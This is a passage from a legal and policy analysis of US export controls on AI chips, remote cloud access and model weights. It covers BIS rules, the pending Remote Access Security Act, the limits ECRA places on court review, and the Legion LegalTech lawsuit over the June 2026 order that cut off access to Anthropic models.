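BIS calls the control "a logical extension of existing controls" on sending chips to Chinese-headquartered companies. It put the control in part 744 of the EAR. The authority line for that part cites ECRA as a whole, along with the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and several other laws, but doesn't link any provision to a particular control.

For new shipments, Commerce's best statutory support is its power over exports of items, together with section 4813(a)(2), under which it must keep a list of end uses that threaten national security. BIS also has precedents for regulating remote access by attaching conditions to hardware. Under an older licence exception for computers, it barred nationals of countries such as Iran and North Korea from using the exported machines remotely. In 2009 it said that this condition still applied when the owner used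 the machine to provide a service outside the EAR, although it found the condition unworkable for clouds that spread each job over many machines. A chip rule in the Federal Register (2026) made sales to China conditional on the buyer screening its remote users.

In its press release, BIS (2026) said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. In *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. ECRA directs the President to act mainly through the Secretary of Commerce, but Commerce did issue the rule, and other departments have long had a say in export controls. The authorship probably matters more for how well Commerce can explain the rule than for whether it had the power to issue it.

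### The same rental in Malaysia and Virginia

Suppose that a Chinese company wants to rent 2,000 H100s to train a commercial model, with no military connection.

If the chips are in a Malaysian data centre, section 744.24 applies. A seller that knows about the customer needs a licence to ship the chips there. If the chips are already there, the operator needs a licence before it takes on the customer. The chips are under US jurisdiction even though they were made in Taiwan, because BIS kept its worldwide direct product rule for advanced chips. The November rule also requires a licence for five countries (Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil), whoever the data centre's customers are, unless the buyer is a company headquartered in the United States.

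A foreign company that rents chips in Virginia probably doesn't need a licence. Installing a chip there is not an export, and an in-country transfer has to take place in a foreign country, even though BIS wrote that the control covers data centres "wherever located". The deemed export rule doesn't apply because it excludes hardware, and in 2009 BIS described this kind of service as outside the EAR. The company can probably take its trained weights home too, now that 4E091 is gone. Only the May 2025 policy statement could apply, and it requires knowledge of a military-intelligence or weapons purpose.

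This follows from the statute, because a control on chip exports doesn't apply to chips that stay in the United States. But it gives Chinese companies a reason to move their work to American data centres, which is strange if the aim is to keep them from using large numbers of advanced chips.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would amend ECRA so that Commerce could control remote access to an item as well as its movement. Commerce could then require a licence for the rental in Virginia. BIS would still have to write rules before any restriction took effect.

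The House passed its version, H.R. 2683, in January 2026. The Senate's version, S. 3519, was in committee when IAPS compared the two after the June 2026 letter to Anthropic. Either bill will lapse if both chambers have not passed it by the time this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

The Senate text is narrower. It covers only access through IaaS to items on the Commerce Control List by a "foreign person of concern", a term for governments, companies and people tied to China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran or North Korea. According to IAPS's summary, a company counts if it is located or headquartered in one of those places or subject to its jurisdiction. The text might therefore not cover a Chinese group's subsidiary headquartered in Singapore, although section 744.24 covers it through its parent.

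IAPS objects to a different gap in the Senate text, which doesn't cover platform services, where the cloud company manages the machines and the customer supplies only data and settings. A Chinese company that couldn't rent chips directly could train the same model on a managed platform. IAPS recommends covering platforms as well, which seems right if the purpose is to control training.

The harder dispute is over software as a service, where the customer uses a finished program over the internet. Most AI models reach the public this way, and IAPS reads the House definition of remote access as covering such services. The House text could therefore give BIS the clear power over access to models that it lacked when it wrote to Anthropic. BIS might not even need to put weights back on the control list, because someone who prompts a model is also, in a sense, remotely using the controlled chips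 that run it.

The case against including software is that it would give the executive branch power over a vast range of ordinary online services. IAPS takes that risk seriously but doesn't consider it decisive. It suggests that Congress could use the bill to set out what BIS may and may not control, so that BIS would rely less on powers that don't fit AI models. That is a reasonable aim, but the line between platforms and software is hard to draw. IAPS's proposed wording for platforms would cover managed services that let a customer "develop, train, fine-tune, or operate" an AI model. A company that pays to send prompts to a hosted model is arguably operating one, so the Senate could give BIS power over access to models while meaning only to regulate training.

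## What companies objected to, and what a court could review

The companies with the most to lose from the AI Diffusion rule began criticizing it before BIS published it. Most said that they would lose customers or that BIS had rushed the rule. Hardly any questioned whether Commerce had the power to issue it.

### What the companies said

Oracle, a global cloud provider, was among the first to object. Ken Glueck, an executive vice-president, wrote in a blog post on January 5, 2025 that the rule would shrink the global market for American chip companies by 80 percent and push other countries towards Chinese technology. That figure looks too high, because the published rule left sales to eighteen partner countries largely free and let most other countries buy chips up to a cap.

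Nvidia's head of government affairs, Ned Finkle, said on January 13 that the rule would restrict technology already found in ordinary gaming computers and do nothing for American security. In February Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked the new administration to drop the caps on middle-tier countries such as Switzerland and Poland but keep the security standards for data centres. He argued that customers who couldn't count on a supply of American chips would turn to China.

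The trade groups also complained about the process. John Neuffer, who runs the Semiconductor Industry Association, said the government was rushing out a major policy change days before a presidential transition, without meaningful input from industry. Jason Oxman of the Information Technology Industry Council had written to the Commerce Secretary a week earlier to ask that BIS publish a proposed rule, so that companies could comment before it took effect. BIS instead issued an interim final rule and took comments until May 15, the day companies had to start complying with most of it.

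Nvidia came closest to a legal objection. Finkle of Nvidia called the rule "sweeping overreach" and said that officials had drafted it "in secret and without proper legislative review". But he didn't name a provision of ECRA that the rule exceeded, and none of these companies or groups publicly argued that the statute doesn't cover model weights. They mostly sell chips or computing power, and Commerce's authority over chip exports is not in serious doubt. They also need licences from BIS, and they had good reason to expect the next administration to be more receptive than a judge.

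Anthropic supported the rule. In April 2025 it asked for three changes: more chips for middle-tier countries that had secure data centres and an agreement with the United States, a cut in the roughly 1,700 H100s that buyers in those countries could get without a licence, and more money for enforcement. Anthropic keeps its weights closed, so ECCN 4E091 would have applied to its most capable models. Its support suggests that at least one leading developer found the control on weights acceptable, though Anthropic also stood to gain from limits on its Chinese competitors' chips.

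### Why no court ruled on the rule

The companies lobbied but did not sue, and they had no reason to sue after BIS announced the rescission in May, two days before the main compliance date. A company would then have struggled to show a court that a rule nobody was enforcing had harmed it. A small risk of enforcement remained. Pillsbury pointed out that ECRA has a five-year limitation period, so a later administration could in theory have pursued companies for exports made while the rule was still on the books.

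A company that did sue would have faced a larger obstacle in ECRA itself. Most challenges to federal regulations rely on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which governs how agencies make decisions and how courts review them. But 50 U.S.C. § 4821(a) provides that functions under ECRA "shall not be subject to" most of the APA, including section 553 and sections 701 to 706.

Section 553 requires agencies to give notice of a proposed rule and take comments on it. Without that requirement, BIS could lawfully refuse Oxman's request. Sections 701 to 706 allow people harmed by an agency's action to sue, and require courts to set aside action that is arbitrary or exceeds the agency's authority. Without those sections, a company can't win by showing that BIS ignored the costs or gave poor reasons. Most of the companies' arguments in early 2025 were therefore for BIS or Congress to consider, and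 a court could have done little with them.

Congress made an exception for civil penalties, which BIS can impose only after a formal hearing. A company accused of breaking a rule could contest the charge at that hearing, and a criminal defendant could probably argue that the statute didn't cover its conduct, but both would have to wait for the government to bring a case against them.

Anyone who wants to stop a rule earlier can bring only a constitutional claim or an ultra vires claim, which argues that the agency acted wholly outside its powers. In *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, Dong (2026) relies on *Webster v. Doe*, a 1988 Supreme Court decision, to argue that ECRA does not bar constitutional claims.

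### How hard an ultra vires claim is to win

The leading case on ultra vires claims under ECRA concerns Changji Esquel, a textile company in Xinjiang. In 2020 Commerce put the company on the Entity List for using forced labour, which it denied. ECRA directs Commerce to list foreign persons who threaten national security and foreign policy "pursuant to the policy" in a paragraph that mentions weapons, terrorism, hostile military programmes and critical infrastructure. Human rights appear in a different paragraph, so Changji argued that Commerce could not list a company for abusing them.

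That is a respectable reading of the text, and the company lost. Katsas (2022), in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo*, wrote for the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that hears many challenges to federal agencies. A plaintiff, he explained, must show three things:

- Congress ruled out ordinary review by implication and not expressly.
- The plaintiff has no other way to get the claim reviewed.
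- The agency plainly exceeded its powers and broke a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory".

Katsas decided the case on the last of these. ECRA also lets Commerce "undertake any other action as is necessary to carry out this subchapter", provided that no other law prohibits it. Protecting human rights is one of the statute's stated purposes, so he held that listing abusers fell comfortably within this power. Changji argued that Congress, by naming some grounds for listing, had excluded all others. Katsas replied that this kind of inference is weak against an agency even in ordinary review, and weaker still in an ultra vires case. He also gave Commerce more deference because the case concerned foreign affairs and national security.

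Changji had also asked for a less demanding test, arguing that Congress had withdrawn only APA review. The court had rejected that argument days earlier in a case brought by FedEx, which objected that Commerce could penalise it for aiding an export violation even if it didn't know what was in a package. The D.C. Circuit (2022) held that Commerce's reading of the law was not ultra vires. The ruling would have mattered to cloud companies too, because BIS based its warning to them in Red Flag 28 on aiding and abetting.

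Several good arguments against controls on AI are much weaker under this test. The statute's list of activities by US persons omits AI and cloud services, which is strong evidence, as a matter of statutory interpretation, that Commerce can't regulate those services directly. But like Changji's argument, this one is an inference from what Congress left out. Other arguments depend on BIS's own regulations, such as the definition of a release or the list of countries in the military-intelligence rule. Katsas doubted that an agency's breach of its own regulations can support an ultra vires claim.

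A challenger could still distinguish the case, because the parties disputed only Commerce's reason for restricting exports to Changji, not whether it was restricting exports. Regulating something that isn't an export would require a much broader reading of BIS's residual power, since "carrying out" an export control statute presumably means controlling exports. The D.C. Circuit has also said it will correct an error that is "patently a misconstruction of the Act". Treating a prompt from Paris as an export of the model might be such an error, though treating the transmission of a weights file as an export almost certainly isn't.

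In June 2025 the Supreme Court narrowed that route in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas*, a case about a licence to store nuclear waste. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that an ultra vires claim succeeds only if the agency acted entirely in excess of its powers and contrary to a specific prohibition in a statute. An arguable legal error is not enough. He also repeated the D.C. Circuit's comparison of such a claim to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate long throw at the end of an American football game.

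ECRA has few prohibitions specific enough to support a court challenge, and none expressly forbids Commerce from controlling model weights or remote access. Dong, who works at a legal advocacy group, found one that is relevant to a different dispute. The Trump administration had made some licences for chip sales to China conditional on the government receiving a share of the revenue, and section 4815(c) says that "no fee may be charged" in connection with a licence application. The government could reply that its 25 percent charge on some chips is an import duty, not a fee, but the plaintiff would at least have a specific prohibition to cite.

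The interagency process in section 4817 is probably the closest thing to a requirement that a court could review. If BIS imposed an interim control under that section alone and skipped the process, the control would be open to legal challenge. BIS can avoid that risk by also citing its general powers, as it did for the AI Diffusion rule.

Moloney (2025), in *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, worries about a different Supreme Court decision. *Loper Bright* (2024) ended judicial deference to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, and BIS relies heavily on broad terms such as "national security" when it adds companies to the Entity List. The concern applies less to BIS than to most agencies, because the Court based *Loper Bright* on section 706 of the APA, one of the sections that don't apply to actions under ECRA. A judge might still read ECRA more independently than before, and the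 decision could matter a good deal if an enforcement case ever reached a court.

### The major questions argument

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it decides a matter of vast economic or political significance. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine by name in *West Virginia v. EPA* in 2022, when it stopped the Environmental Protection Agency from using an old provision to move power generation away from coal.

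A challenger would argue that the AI Diffusion rule set the terms on which most of the world could buy AI chips, and that Commerce claimed this power under a statute that never mentions AI. The argument is stronger against the June 2026 letter to Anthropic. That letter effectively took two general-purpose products away from everyone, and it relied on a theory of exports that BIS had rejected for cloud computing.

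Commerce has a good defence of its controls on chips and weights. Congress told it to keep a list of controlled items and require licences for them, and expected the list to change as technology did. Adding an important item is the agency's ordinary work, even if the economic effects are enormous. This defence doesn't help much with remote access, where the dispute is about whether an export has taken place.

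Commerce would also argue that the major questions doctrine shouldn't apply to national security and foreign affairs, where Congress usually means to give the President broad discretion. Justice Kavanaugh made that argument in a separate opinion in June 2025, noting that the Court had never applied the doctrine there.

The Court considered the argument in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided in February 2026. President Trump had imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president "regulate" imports during an emergency. The Court held, six to three, that this power does not include imposing tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts relied partly on the major questions doctrine and saw no exception to it for emergencies or for tariffs' effects on foreign affairs, but only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part of his opinion. The three liberal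 justices thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. The three dissenters, including Justice Kavanaugh, would not have applied the doctrine to foreign affairs.

So Commerce can no longer assume that invoking foreign affairs will settle the argument. But no majority supported applying the doctrine there, and Roberts stressed that tariffs are taxes, which the Constitution assigns to Congress. He left open what the Court would do with other powers that touch on foreign affairs. A challenger could correctly reply that the Constitution also gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, but Congress plainly delegated much of that power in ECRA, including the power to require export licences.

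The part of the decision that had a majority may be more useful to a challenger. Six justices declined to read "regulate" to cover tariffs, even in a statute written for emergencies. A court that took the same approach to "export" might well decline to read it to cover a conversation with a model.

The review bar makes even this uncertain. IEEPA has no exemption from the APA like ECRA's, and the Court interpreted it without applying the ultra vires test. The major questions doctrine is also hard to reconcile with that test, because an unclear statute counts against the agency under the doctrine but usually lets it win an ultra vires case. A challenger might try to avoid these limits by arguing that an agency acting without statutory power violates the Constitution by usurping the power of Congress. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), however, the Supreme Court refused to treat every claim that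 an official exceeded a statute as a constitutional one.

### What the pending bills show

Critics of Commerce's position often point to two bills in Congress. The ENFORCE Act would have named model weights in ECRA, and the Remote Access Security Act would add remote access. The critics argue that these bills would be unnecessary if Commerce already had the powers. Rozenshtein makes this argument about remote access.

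Changji made the same argument, pointing to a bill that would have added serious human rights abuses to the grounds for listing. Both houses had passed versions of it. Katsas answered that the bill would still be useful if Commerce already had the power, because it would settle the dispute and make using that power a duty rather than a choice. He also said that a later Congress's actions are not a legitimate guide to what an earlier Congress enacted.

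Courts give unenacted bills more weight under the major questions doctrine. In *West Virginia*, the Court counted Congress's repeated rejection of similar programmes against the EPA. But Congress never voted down the ENFORCE Act, which lapsed after a committee approved it by a wide margin, and the House passed the remote access bill.

The bills are decent evidence of what legislators and their advisers believed about the law. Many of them evidently thought BIS lacked the power to control remote access, and BIS's own opinions on cloud computing gave them good reason to. The ENFORCE Act is weaker evidence that they thought the same about weights, and BIS controlled them without it. The bills don't change what the 2018 text means.

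### The First Amendment

A free speech claim is attractive to challengers because constitutional claims don't have to meet the ultra vires test. It also has some precedent in the challenges researchers brought against export controls on encryption software in the 1990s. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

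The comparison is weak for a control on weights alone, because nobody reads model weights for the ideas in them. It is stronger for a model's answers, which people do read, and Americans have a right to receive information as well as to publish it. The government would argue that it is restricting a dangerous capability, not an opinion. Even if the First Amendment applies, a court could more easily uphold a narrow control on help with cyberattacks than a ban on every answer to every foreigner.

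### Legion Legaltech v. United States

The first known lawsuit over the June 2026 letter came from one of Anthropic's customers. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, sued in the federal district court in Washington on June 23. It had built its platform on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". It asked the court to set the order aside and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime.

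Anthropic was not a party to Legion's suit. As a customer, Legion had to show that the government, not Anthropic's own decision, had caused its loss. Its complaint, quoted in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, says that Anthropic "took no independent action" and cut off access under threat of enforcement. Because that seems right, and Legion also claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, standing to sue was probably the easier part of its case.

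Legion alleged that the order exceeded ECRA, IEEPA and the APA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The APA claim faces an obstacle in section 4821(a), which exempts functions exercised under ECRA from APA review. Legion could argue that an order outside ECRA is not a "function" under ECRA, but the D.C. Circuit considers that kind of argument under ultra vires review.

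On ECRA, Legion argued that no entry on the control list covers access to a model hosted in the cloud. That is correct, and was even while 4E091 was in force, because that entry covered only the weights. But Commerce had used an end-use control, which can apply to items without a specific entry. Legion's better argument is that giving a customer access is neither a release nor an export. It could also point to the breadth of the letter, which Just Security calls unprecedented, noting that Commerce has typically used "is informed" letters for dealings with specific parties.

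The IEEPA claim depends on that statute's exemption of "informational materials" from control. According to Harvard Law Review, Fable 5 and its outputs arguably qualify. But ECRA has no such exemption, and Commerce cited ECRA, so Legion has the difficult task of showing that the order depended on IEEPA. The formal authority line for that part of the EAR does list IEEPA, which gives Legion's argument a little support.

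Commerce withdrew the licence requirement a week after Legion sued, which removed most of what the company wanted a court to undo. Courts usually dismiss a case as moot once they can no longer give the plaintiff useful relief. They make an exception when the government voluntarily stops the challenged conduct but could easily resume it. Legion could invoke that exception because Commerce withdrew the letter without conceding that it had lacked the power to send it. The government could answer that the letter concerned one reported jailbreak, and that a future order would involve different facts. As of early December 2026, no ruling on Legion's claims is known, and it is unclear whether the case is still pending.
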